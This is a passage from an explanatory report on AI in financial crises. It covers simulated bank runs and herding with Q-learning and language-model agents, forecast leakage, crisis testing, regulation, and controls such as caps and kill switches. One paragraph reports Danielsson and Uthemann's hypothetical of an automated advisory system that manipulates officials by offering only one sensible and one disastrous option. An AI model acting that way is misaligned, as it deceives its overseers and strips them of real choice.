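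However, a slow learner is also slow to respond to a real change of regime. If losses became five times as common, staying would lose 1.1 on average, so the agent should leave. Suppose its estimate of the value of staying starts at 0.58 and a loss arrives every tenth round. With a learning rate of 0.1, it leaves at the first loss, after 10 rounds, but with a rate of 0.01 it leaves only at the fourth, after 40. No single learning rate suits both a rare loss in a stable market and the first loss of a new regime, and the agent can't distinguish the two from one loss.

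Investors in the simulated fund also affect each other. Suppose θ is 0.8, everyone stays, and each investor values staying at 1.6. Each default multiplies that value by 0.9, so five in a row lower it to 0.94, less than the 1 from redeeming. The chance of five defaults in any given five episodes is only one in 3,125, but each level of θ comes up about 20,000 times in training. A default hits everyone who stayed, so their values fall together and they leave together. If an investor later tries staying after the others have left, staying pays only about 1.05 on average, slightly more than redeeming.

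Further tests by Anand and colleagues fit this explanation. At θ = 0.8, investors at every learning rate first learned to stay, but those with higher rates later drifted back to redeeming. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, investors switched from redeeming to staying at a θ about 20 points lower. Anand and colleagues argue that constant exploration would make the values more accurate but is unrealistic because exploring costs money. A real fund would have to keep buying into markets where its model predicts losses.

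In pricing studies, Q-learning programs have learned to keep prices high, which benefits all of them. Anand and colleagues point out that the investors in their fund coordinate just as well, but on an outcome that leaves them all worse off.

### Language models in the same fund

The second kind of investor was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. Anand and colleagues sent it a separate request for each of the 30 investors, using the same prompt each time. They instructed the model to maximise its return, gave it the payoff formula with its values, and asked for a one-word answer, "redeem" or "stay". They ran this three times across 25 levels of θ and compared the results with economic theory, since no people played the game.

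All the copies redeemed when θ was below 0.5, and all stayed when it was above 0.76. Between those levels, some redeemed and others stayed. Default risk made almost no difference, because the model compared average payoffs instead of learning from losses.

The disagreement did not come from bad arithmetic. At θ = 0.55, staying stops being worthwhile once 13.3 other investors redeem, and the model's written reasoning put the figure at 13.6 on average. The copies differed in what they assumed about each other. Those that assumed everyone would choose the better outcome stayed, and those that assumed a coin toss or planned for the worst redeemed. Anand and colleagues had set the model's randomness to zero, but tiny numerical differences between requests were enough to send it down different lines of reasoning. (They used another language model to sort the reasoning, and a model's written reasoning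 is not always what produced its answer.)

The copies' assumptions converged when each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. They all assumed that the others would redeem if their readings fell below some cut-off. This is the textbook solution, and in this fund it gives a cut-off of about 0.57. Some copies named the relevant theory in their reasoning. Like an exam question, the prompt stated the size and distribution of the errors, which investors in a real fund are not told. The result may therefore mainly show that the model recognised a familiar problem.

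The wording mattered too. With a prompt that described the same choice in abstract terms, without mentioning funds or investors, fewer copies redeemed.

### Herding among language-model traders

Herding means ignoring one's own information to follow the market. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested language models for herding by substituting them for the 32 finance professionals in an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run in London.

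The traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each one can see the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the signal, the trader states what they will do if it is good and if it is bad. A trader who would buy in both cases, after the others have mostly bought, is herding.

In the simple version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so a trader always does best by following their own signal. In the harder version, the market maker who sets the price thinks there is probably no news and moves it too slowly. The traders know there is news, so copying one another can be profitable.

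Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The prompts followed the professionals' written instructions and added the current price, past trades and each agent's own earlier reasoning. Each version had four sessions of eight rounds.

| | Professionals | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple version: followed own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% |
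| Simple version: herded | 4.9% | 0% |
| Harder version: followed own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Harder version: herded | 6.2% | 0% |

Individual models differed widely from the averages. In the simple version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro fully followed their signals only 37% and 38% of the time, less often than the professionals. In many of their other decisions, they followed one signal and declined to trade on the other.

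Not herding was also often a mistake. In one case, the earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered only the signal's 70% accuracy and valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it chose to sell on a bad signal. With the earlier trades included, the asset's expected value was 83 even with a bad signal, so selling meant an expected loss of about 21. In the harder version, herding would have been more profitable in about 37% of the models' decisions.

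Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding would be profitable, to mimic the tuning a financial firm would probably do. Profitable herding rose from 0% to 47% of decisions. The original result therefore describes these models with a general prompt, which a profit-seeking firm has reason to change. Profitable herding can still endanger the market. Optimal and suboptimal herding have the same effect on extreme losses, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which describes the early evidence on AI herding as mixed.

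The models followed their signals 98.5% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, leaving the logic of the problem unchanged, the figure fell to 50.8%, and in a quarter of decisions the models traded in the wrong direction on both signals.

### Bank runs with newer models

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) used models available in September 2026. In its main game, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to leave their money in a bank. A depositor who withdraws gets 1 for each unit deposited, and one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank has little cash and must sell long-term assets at 85% of face value once the cash runs out. By the paper's figures, it becomes insolvent when depositors have withdrawn about 8.5 of the 15 units.

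They also tested a borrower with eight lenders, whose loans come due at different times and who can renew them or demand repayment. In each episode one model played every depositor or lender, and there were five episodes per model:

| Model | Bank survived | Borrower survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
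| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The bank failed in 77% of episodes and the borrower in 83%, although both would have survived if everyone had stayed. DeepSeek's model was perfect in one game and failed every time in the other, so a supervisor could not certify a model as safe based on one test.

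These results are compatible with those of Anand and colleagues, although they look much worse. Fu and colleagues chose figures for the bank in the range where the outcome depends on what depositors expect of each other, which is also where the copies of R1 disagreed. Anand and colleagues' investors decided only once, so a partial run only reduced the payoff of those who stayed. In Fu and colleagues' bank, partial withdrawals added up over 12 rounds, and everyone saw them.

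Two features of the design probably encouraged runs. First, depositors reported a probability of withdrawing, and the computer used it to decide at random whether they withdrew. If every depositor reported only 7% in every round, about 58% of them would have left by the end, enough to break the bank. The reported probabilities rose far higher, towards 53%, but small early ones could have started the process. Second, the prompt asked the model to simulate a depositor rather than maximise its return, and included a reminder that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of higher risk. The model may therefore have reproduced a pattern from the many accounts of bank runs in its training data.

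Fu and colleagues found that the bank's failure rate fell to 26% when depositors could form a group whose members agreed not to withdraw without notice, although the bank still failed every time with GPT-5.6 Terra. The study had no human participants, so nobody knows whether people would have done better under the same rules.

Two other studies look at asset prices. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports human-like biases among language-model traders and suggests that regulators could counter these biases through prompts. *Machine Spirits* (2026) recreates a laboratory market with six agents and fifty periods, and argues that some earlier experiments may have looked calm because their agents were too alike.

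### What carries over to real markets

The failure rates depend on figures that the researchers chose, so they do not apply to real markets. Fu and colleagues state that their results are not forecasts of real crises, and Hansen and Lee stressed in 2025 that they were not trying to model a realistic market.

None of the simulated markets has a central bank, and adding one would affect the two kinds of investor differently. If a central bank bought the mutual fund's assets at full price, redemptions would cost the remaining investors nothing. The range from 0.5 to 0.76 would disappear, and the language models' choices would no longer have a reason to differ. The Q-learning investors would probably still redeem too often, since defaults would still lower the value they assign to staying. A guarantee that limited their losses would help them more, judging by the test in which a default paid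 0.75.

Capital rules could matter just as much. If the owners of the simulated bank in Fu and colleagues' study added one unit of cash, about 7% of deposits, the bank could survive withdrawals of about 14.6 of the 15 units instead of 8.5. A smaller improvement helped little. With somewhat more cash and better assets, the bank could survive withdrawals of about 11.5 units, but it still failed in 17 of 20 episodes with four of the models, compared with 19 of 20 before.

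The simulations are also easier than real markets in some ways. In the mutual-fund, herding and bank-run experiments, the agents had only two or three actions to choose from. The prompts told the language models how the payoffs worked, and the Q-learning investors had 500,000 episodes to learn them. In a real run, an investor doesn't know how much a fund will lose on its sales or how many others are able to leave. Most of the experiments also used copies of a single model, whereas real markets mix people, hand-written rules and many kinds of learned system. Anand and colleagues leave such mixed markets to future work.

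The hot stove effect is the finding most likely to carry over to real systems, because it follows from the update rule and does not depend on a prompt. But real systems have seen far fewer crises than the Q-learning investors, whose training included thousands of defaults, so they may take too much risk before they become too cautious. The agent in the 98% example has a 36% chance of getting through its first 50 rounds without a loss. Until a loss comes, it overvalues staying, at up to 1.0 instead of 0.58, and afterwards it stays away too long. Renaissance's account of 2020 fits the same pattern, with too little protection in the crash and too much in the rebound, although nobody outside the firm knows whether its models learn this way.

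## Testing and adapting models before a crisis

Simulations can show how a type of program tends to behave, but a bank also needs to know how its own model would perform in a crisis unlike any in its training data. The bank can test the model beforehand on past and invented crises, and set up an alarm for unfamiliar inputs.

### Leaving out a whole crisis

The most direct test is to train the model without data from a past crisis and see how it performs on that crisis. For 2008, a bank has to remove the crisis from every country's records, along with the years just before and after it. Otherwise the model can learn about American losses in 2008 from British ones, as it could under Bluwstein and colleagues' random split. The bank then repeats the test for each crisis in its records.

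Leaving a crisis out of the training data doesn't stop the model from learning from later events. If the training data for the 2008 test include 2020, the model has examples of emergency measures that nobody had tried in 2008. A time-ordered test, such as the one by Beutel and colleagues, avoids this by training only on data from before each forecast, but the models used for early forecasts then have few crises to learn from.

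The test should also use the figures that forecasters had at the time, because statistical offices revise them. The first official estimate, in January 2009, was that US GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. Later estimates put the fall at more than 8%. Testing a model on the later figures would give it information that no forecaster had at the start of 2009 about the depth of the recession.

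Even choosing a model by its test result can make the test unreliable. Suppose analysts try 20 useless designs, each with a 5% chance of passing the 2008 test by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and if they keep that one, its 2008 result is very weak evidence that it works.

An average score can also hide poor performance in a crisis. Suppose two models forecast a bank's loan losses over 96 calm quarters and four crisis quarters. The first is wrong by 0.2 points in calm quarters and 3 points in the crisis, for an average error of 0.312 points. The second is wrong by 0.3 points and 1 point, for an average of 0.328. The first model has the lower average error, although its error in the crisis is three times as large. Reporting each crisis separately would reveal this, and would also show whether a good overall result came from a single event.

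### Language models trained on accounts of past crises

Time-ordered tests don't work in the usual way for language models, because a current model asked to forecast 2008 from 2007 data has already trained on many accounts of what happened in 2008. Stevanović tried to cancel out this look-ahead leakage in his inflation experiment.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested how well GPT-4o could recall economic data from before October 2023, when its training data ended. The model could give the exact level of the S&P 500 on certain dates and unemployment rates to a tenth of a point. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether each quarter's GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later quarters within its training data, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after its training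 data ended, it was right only 40% of the time. There were too few of these quarters to estimate its skill well, but a forecaster with a true accuracy of 98% would almost never do so badly.

A low score before the cutoff would not have proved that the model was free of leakage, because it might have been imitating a less informed forecaster. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that once a model has trained on the outcomes, its answers alone can't show how well it would have forecast without that training. The problem also affects tasks that don't look like forecasting. In one of their examples, a model classifies the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might call the article optimistic, but one also trained on accounts of the crash might call it negative.

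Removing names and dates does not reliably stop a model from recognising the company or period. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year from a call with investors in which the researchers had masked the names, numbers, places and dates. It also recognised every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Masking would probably work even worse for 2008, because falling house prices, failing investment banks and interest rates near zero are enough to identify the period.

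In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked for leakage by changing only the dates in a prompt. One version was set in May 2005, with US interest rates at 3.0%, growth at 3.6% and inflation at 3.5%. The other had the same figures but was set in February 2030. In both versions, they told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except these figures. If the model followed that instruction, the two sets of forecasts should have been about the same.

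Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this test for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version, using Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed, and the forecasts differed significantly on several dates, including November 2008. A model could also fail because it reacts to the date itself, for example by associating 2030 with science fiction. They partly ruled this out by comparing forecasts for different future dates, which mostly differed much less.

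They also point to a second bias, which would remain even if a model never used later information. A model asked about 2008 can draw on speeches and policy details from that year that are not in the prompt. It will have much less of this background in a crisis that begins after its release, so its scores on past crises may overstate how well it will do. Searching the internet for current news can partly supply the missing background.

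Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured recall for individual companies. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. Their measure is

recall = P(up) + P(down).

Kodak's shares soared on 29 July 2020 after news of a government loan. Without seeing any news, the model gave a probability of about 0.9999 that they would rise that day. Average recall fell almost to zero just after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

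They then had the model forecast share returns from headlines. An increase of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. This is good evidence of leakage but not proof, since large news stories may be both easier to remember and easier to interpret. The effect disappeared in 2024, as expected if leakage were the cause, but recall was then so close to zero that there was little variation to test.

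The cleanest remedy for leakage is to test a model only on events after its release. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by evaluating models' estimates of economic indicators in real time. Another remedy is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Gao and colleagues cite one such model, but it has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so its result on 2008 would be weak evidence of how they would perform. *Large Language Models* (2024) argues more optimistically that economists can manage leakage by choosing models and designing studies carefully. That seems right for many research questions, but a model can't be tested live on a systemic crisis until one occurs.

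### Invented crises

Banks and regulators also test models on scenarios that have not happened, such as house prices falling by a third while unemployment reaches 12%. Such a scenario supplies the inputs x but not the outcomes y, so nobody can calculate the model's error. They can only check whether its predictions are plausible, for example whether predicted losses rise with unemployment. A random forest that predicts the same losses at 8% and 12% unemployment would look suspicious.

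Some researchers train a generator, a model that produces artificial data resembling real crises. Suppose a bank's records contain five crises with peak loan losses of 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%. The mean is 5%, the standard deviation is about 1.6 points, and the standard error of the mean is 0.7 points. If a generator fits a bell curve to these figures and produces 10,000 artificial crises, the standard error calculated from them is 0.016 points. The uncertainty about the average loss in real crises is still 0.7 points, because the artificial crises add no new information.

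The extremes are even less reliable. Under the fitted curve, losses exceed 10% in about one crisis in 1,300. If the bank accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the mean and spread from only five crises, the figure rises to about one in 45. Both estimates assume that losses follow a bell curve, and five crises are too few to confirm that. A more complicated generator could reproduce the links between house prices, unemployment and losses in past crises, but it would have no data on links that first appear in the next crisis.

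Invented data are more useful for finding out how much a wrong model would cost. The bank in the loan example could assume that 12% of applicants rated at a 6% risk of default will default. Its expected profit of £2.04 million on 10,000 such loans would then become an expected loss of £1.92 million. The bank can judge whether it could survive that loss without knowing how likely it is.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

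A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far a new case is from the training data and gives an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. A simple version expresses each input's distance from its training average m in standard deviations s:

D² = ((x₁ − m₁)/s₁)² + ((x₂ − m₂)/s₂)² + …

Suppose a fund's model uses a volatility index, which averaged 15 in training with a standard deviation of 4, and the gap between corporate and government bond yields, which averaged 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.3. One morning the index is at 27, three standard deviations above average, and the gap is 2.1 points, two above, so D² is 9 + 4 = 13. If the inputs are independent and follow bell curves, only 1% of ordinary days have a D² above 9.2. A detector with that threshold would raise an alarm.

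A fuller version, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for inputs that normally move together. If volatility and the yield gap have a correlation of 0.9, it is unusual for one to be a standard deviation above average while the other is a standard deviation below, even though neither value is unusual alone. A day with that combination has a D² of 20.

Even in calm markets, a fund that checks every trading day with a 1% threshold will get two or three alarms a year. An alarm also doesn't mean the model is wrong, since its formula may still hold for the new inputs.

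The more serious problem is that D² does not include outcomes. In the loan example, the applicant's chance of default rose from 6% to 12% while her file stayed the same, so D² would not change and no threshold could detect the rise. If the bank accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would need the final results of about 180 such loans for a 90% chance of noticing the change. It could have made thousands more loans by the time those results arrived.

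### Recognising a regime and predicting its arrival

A detector may recognise a crisis that has begun without helping anyone predict when the next one will start. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, tries to separate these problems with a formula for how much a model's error rises when crisis days become more common:

rise in error = (future crisis share − training crisis share) × (error in a crisis − error in calm)

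For example, a model might be wrong on 10% of calm days and 40% of crisis days. If the share of crisis days rises from 5% to 45%, its overall error rate rises by 0.40 × 0.30, or 12 percentage points.

Poudel tested this on ten share indices from 2000 to 2025, using five types of model that predicted whether prices would rise or fall the next day. Each model trained on eight years of data and forecast the following two. A statistical method identified volatile periods, which Poudel counted as crises. A penalty based on the actual share of crisis days in the forecast years had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the change in error. When the penalty used only information from the training years, the correlation was 0.084, no better than chance. Yet a classifier could tell calm days from crisis days with about 96% accuracy.

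These numbers are less impressive than they look. Poudel calculated both the penalty and the change in error from the same difference in crisis shares, which accounts for much of the 0.729. The classifier's task was probably easy too, because volatility was one of the standard inputs and also helped define the crisis days.

The 0.084 may be too pessimistic for a different reason. The forecast used the chance of entering a crisis the next day as an estimate of the share of days spent in crisis over two years. These can differ widely. For example, if markets enter a crisis on 1% of calm days and leave it on 3% of crisis days, the long-run share of days in crisis is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%, not 1%. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well a better forecast of crisis timing could do.

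The same paper includes a more informative proof, which involves two possible crises that follow identical calm periods but require opposite predictions. A model trained only on the calm period will make the same prediction for both crises, so it will be wrong in one of them no matter how much calm data it is trained on.

### Looking for similar days

Instead of retraining a model, a fund could have it look up similar past periods, much as Stevanović gave more weight to months that resembled the present. In *History Rhymes*, Khanna, Berger and colleagues (2025) built such a system from S&P 500 data for 2007 to 2023. For each new day, it finds the five past days with the most similar news, inflation, unemployment, growth and bond yields. A logistic regression then combines the news from those days with current market data to predict whether the next day's opening price will be above the previous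 close.

They tested it on Apple and Exxon Mobil shares in 2024 and report that it was the only version to make money on both. The profit factor is total gains divided by total losses, and the Sharpe ratio is average return relative to volatility:

| Method | Apple: profit factor | Apple: Sharpe ratio | Exxon: profit factor | Exxon: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market data only | 0.76 | −1.58 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
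| All data, no look-up | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.89 | 2.65 |
| Look-up by news and economy | 1.18 | 0.95 | 1.16 | 0.61 |

On Exxon, the model with only market data also made money and had a higher Sharpe ratio. The Exxon results probably contain an error too. A profit factor of 0.89 means the strategy lost money, while a Sharpe ratio of 2.65 means it made a lot. Under the usual definitions, these can't both be true.

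The system's predictions on Apple had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Its F1 score, which combines the share of rises it caught with the share of its predicted rises that were right, fell from 0.73 in earlier tests to 0.49. This was the largest drop of any version. A Sharpe ratio of 0.95 over one year is within about one standard error of zero, and the test ignored trading costs.

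There was also no crisis in 2024. A system like this always finds five nearest days, even if none of them is close. In the examples Khanna and colleagues give for Apple, 31 January 2020 and 19 July 2018 appear among the closest matches for dates in January, February and September 2024. A fund could add a distance threshold to the look-up, so that the system reports when it finds no good match.

### What supervisors require

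On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk since 2011, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion of assets. It lists out-of-sample and out-of-time tests among possible model checks, but does not list tests on crisis periods held out of training. It excludes generative and agentic AI. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

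The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the regulators involved, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds of AI the new guidance leaves out.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate capital requirements using their own models. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation sets legally binding rules for these models. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

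| | US guidance | UK SS1/23 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of use | Extra analysis before new uses; possible limits on models used before validation | Restrictions or a ban on use when a model has serious flaws | Human review to ensure appropriate use |
| Monitoring | Checks as clients, products and markets change | Regular performance tests against set thresholds | Regular comparison of predicted and actual defaults |
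| Overrides | Adjustments to a model's output, but nothing on staff overriding single decisions | Documented adjustments and overrides, with independent review | Records of overrides and analysis of how those loans performed |
| Fallback models | None mentioned | More emphasis on restricting or adjusting a weak model than on a ready replacement | Backup plans as one option under the AI Act |

The US guidance has become less specific about overrides. SR 11-7 included them in routine monitoring because frequent or consistently successful overrides suggest that a model needs revision. Tracking overrides is especially useful early in a crisis. If loan officers suddenly start rejecting applicants the model approves, the bank may learn months before defaults appear that something has changed.

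The lack of attention to fallback models is a bigger weakness. If a bank finds in the first week of a crisis that its credit model has failed, it still has to decide on that week's applications. A simple scorecard tested beforehand might be less accurate in normal years, but it would be available immediately.

### Testing private systems together

These rules mostly have each bank check its own models, which can't show what happens when many systems react to each other. Danielsson and Uthemann propose that an authority's AI system give many private systems the same scenario, add up their responses, and send them the combined result, repeating the process until the responses stop changing.

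Suppose a test starts with a 4% fall in share prices, and each £1 billion of sales lowers prices by another half a point. The systems at three of ten funds would each sell £1 billion, so the authority repeats the test with a fall of 5.5%. At that level six would sell, making the fall 7%. At 7% all ten would sell, making the fall 9%. Testing each fund only once, at 4%, would have missed seven of the ten sales.

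Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that firms know how they would behave under extreme stress, but an automated system can at least be tested repeatedly on the same scenario. The results are useful only if the system would make the decisions in a real crisis. If a fund's managers would take over in a panic, testing its program won't show what they would do.

Testing could be expensive. An authority that tested 100 firms on 50 scenarios, with five rounds and 20 repeated answers per question, would need 500,000 responses. Danielsson and Uthemann say the necessary investments also include data, skilled staff and new legal arrangements. Authorities are often reluctant to share data across borders, or even between divisions of the same agency.

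Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that direct links between systems would avoid part of this problem, since a firm would share its system's reactions but not its data. Their earlier paper suggests that firms might accept links that are active only in an emergency. Such links could help an authority compare rescue measures during a crisis, but would not let it look for dangerous reactions beforehand.

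Firms would also have reasons to give misleading answers. A fund that wants the central bank to support the market could set up its system to answer that it would sell everything without that support. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest comparing answers from several firms and asking the same question in different ways. But Hansen and Lee found that merely swapping the colours that stood for good and bad news changed language models' trades, so inconsistent answers may come from an unreliable model rather than a dishonest firm.

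Danielsson and Uthemann expect authorities to rely on private companies for much of the technology. If the authority and the funds bought their systems from the same supplier, the test could miss the same risks as the funds' systems. The authority would also have to choose the scenarios, and Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that these would probably still look like past crises.

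## Limits on automated decisions during a crisis

Tests cannot cover every possible crisis, so firms and authorities also need limits on what their systems may do during one. They first have to decide which tasks to automate.

### Which tasks to delegate

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for judging whether a task suits an AI system. They rate fraud detection and global crises themselves. The two middle columns below extend their criteria to tasks that they do not rate. (Capital rules set how much of its own money a bank must have behind its loans.)

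| Criterion | Fraud detection | Loan approval | Setting bank capital rules | Resolving a global crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: are there enough cases to learn from? | Ample | Ample, except for deep recessions | Few crises | Very rare or none |
| Mutability: how far can the rules change? | Very little | Little, until the state steps in | A lot, over several years | Completely |
| Objectives: are the goals clear? | Clear | Mostly clear | Disputed | Complex and conflicting |
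| Authority: who would decide? | One body | One bank | Many bodies, in several countries | Many bodies, in several countries |
| Responsibility: is it clear who answers for mistakes? | Mostly | Mostly | Shared | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences: how bad are mistakes? | Small | Small for one loan, large if every loan has the same error | Severe and slow to appear | Very severe |

Fraud detection is the easiest of the three to automate. With capital rules, a program can help estimate how many bank failures a stricter requirement would prevent, but it can't determine how much lending to give up for that safety. Crisis resolution is poorly suited to automation by every criterion, partly because the authorities may still be arguing about their goals.

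Loan approval is harder to classify because its ratings for data and rule stability change over time. In early 2020, lenders had plenty of data and stable rules. A few months later, payment holidays had made the data misleading and state guarantees had changed the rules. A bank could reasonably let a program approve loans in normal times and return the decision to staff in a recession, provided it still had staff who knew how to do the work.

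Even fraud detection could become risky in a bank run. Thousands of customers would make unusually large transfers to accounts they had never paid before, which is also what fraud looks like. A program that blocked those transfers could stop depositors from getting their money without anyone at the bank having decided that.

The criteria have no weights or passing score, and they don't account for how much time is available to decide. Capital rules take years to agree, so leaving that decision to people has little downside. A crisis may allow only hours or minutes, so the pressure to delegate could be greatest for crisis decisions, which are the least suitable for a machine.

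Firms and authorities have seven main ways to limit the tasks they do delegate:

| Control | Who acts | Signal | Speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Staff or the customer | Each decision, or each one above some size | Minutes to days | In use, and required for some tasks |
| Caps | A program, using limits that people set | An order or loan over the limit | Immediate | In force for algorithmic traders in the EU |
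| Kill switch | The firm or the exchange | Faulty orders or large losses | Seconds to minutes | In force for algorithmic traders in the EU |
| Circuit breaker | The exchange | A set fall in prices | Immediate | In force in many markets |
| Simpler rules | The firm | An alarm or poor results | Immediate, if ready | Mostly left to the firm |
| Links between systems | The authority | Signs of stress | Possibly seconds | Proposed |
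| Automatic central bank support | The central bank | A set price or volume of sales | Possibly seconds | Proposed |

### Human approval

Human approval may take more time than is available in a crisis. Ten loan officers who each need ten minutes per file can check 480 files in an eight-hour day. If 2,000 applications arrive every day, the officers have less than two and a half minutes for each. For a program that sends 100 orders a second, a person can approve only the strategy and its limits.

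Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, doubted in a speech at the European Central Bank's June forum that a person could realistically approve every action an AI agent takes (*Agents of change*, 2026). She added that existing regulation was not designed for autonomous agents and that firms might need more sophisticated rules on who is accountable for these agents.

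In *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026), given in Milan on 16 November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr called for strict authentication, explicit consent to each specific action and technical limits on what an AI agent can do. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), he said that large banks were already encountering AI assistants that tried to make transactions in customers' accounts. The banks could not confirm that the assistants were genuine or that the customers had agreed. Barr did not name the banks or say how often this happened.

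Barr's and Breeden's positions are compatible, since Barr was discussing customers' accounts and Breeden was discussing agents in general. But Breeden also listed consent to multiple transactions as an unsolved problem. An assistant is of little benefit if the customer has to approve every purchase, but if she approves a whole class of actions in advance, she may have allowed it to move her savings as soon as bad news appears.

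People also tend to approve what a machine recommends. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated plane, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the problems it failed to point out, compared with about 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Bankers may be more careful than students because their careers are at stake, but they also have more reason to fear blame for overruling a system that turns out to be right.

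Danielsson and Uthemann describe how an automated system could limit the choices of authorities in a crisis. The system compares several responses, then presents only two, one that looks sensible and one that looks disastrous. An official who can't follow how it reached these forecasts has little choice but to accept its advice. They add that a system optimizing for its objective might learn to present the options this way to keep the official from choosing a response it calculates to be worse. They give no example of this happening.

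Human approval works better if the reviewer has independent information. A loan officer who sees only the program's estimate of a 6% chance of default cannot tell that the applicant's real chance is now 12%. She might know if she has spoken to employers in the applicant's trade. A bank could have its officers decide a random sample of applications before they see the program's score, then investigate if their decisions start to differ from the program's.

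### Caps on lending and trading

A cap limits the damage from a wrong model even if no one has noticed that it is wrong. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to check the price, value and volume of each order before it goes to the market, and to limit how many messages their systems send. A program blocks anything over the limit, so the control works as fast as the trading does.

Suppose a bank's program approves 3,000 loans of £10,000 a month, and a recession has turned the expected profit of £204 on each loan into an expected loss of £192. If the bank takes nine months to notice, its expected loss is about £5.2 million. Capping automatic approvals at 500 a month would reduce that to about £860,000. But in a normal month, the cap sends 2,500 good applications to staff, and if there are too few staff to review them and the bank has to refuse them, it gives up £510,000 of expected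 profit. The bank would do better with a loose cap in normal times and a tight one that takes effect after an alarm.

Caps on trading positions can cause the forced sales they are supposed to prevent, as the lender's limit on leverage did in the forced-sale example. A cap on how fast a fund may sell gives buyers time to arrive, but it might not help the fund if its lenders refuse to wait for their money.

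Each firm's cap also limits only that firm's trades. If ten funds may each sell up to 5% of a day's normal trading volume, together they can sell half of it.

### Kill switches

Since January 2018, EU rules have required every investment firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, and its monitoring must alert staff within five seconds of a relevant event. These requirements apply to both learned and hand-written trading algorithms, but not to lending or payments.

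On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders after a faulty software installation and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. If the losses built up at a steady rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. The fault was in old hand-written code, so the case is not evidence about learned models, but a learned model can send bad orders just as quickly.

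It can be hard to tell whether a learned system that sells heavily in a crash is malfunctioning or right. Central Banking's *Central banks’ AI policies must ‘catch up’ with times* reports a warning by Tobias Adrian, head of the International Monetary Fund's monetary and capital markets department, that even expert firms may find it hard to work out why their AI traded as it did in a turbulent market. If the people who can shut the system down can't explain the selling, they may wait too long to act. A firm can instead set the system to shut down automatically at a fixed loss, but this will also stop systems that were right, and many firms may reach their limits on the same day.

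A kill switch also leaves the firm with whatever it already holds. Suppose a program buys £100 million of one bank's shares and is about to sell short £100 million of another's to limit its loss if bank shares fall generally. If someone stops the program between the two trades, the firm loses £5 million when bank shares fall 5%. Someone then has to complete or undo the trade by hand, in a market that may be falling fast.

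### Market-wide circuit breakers

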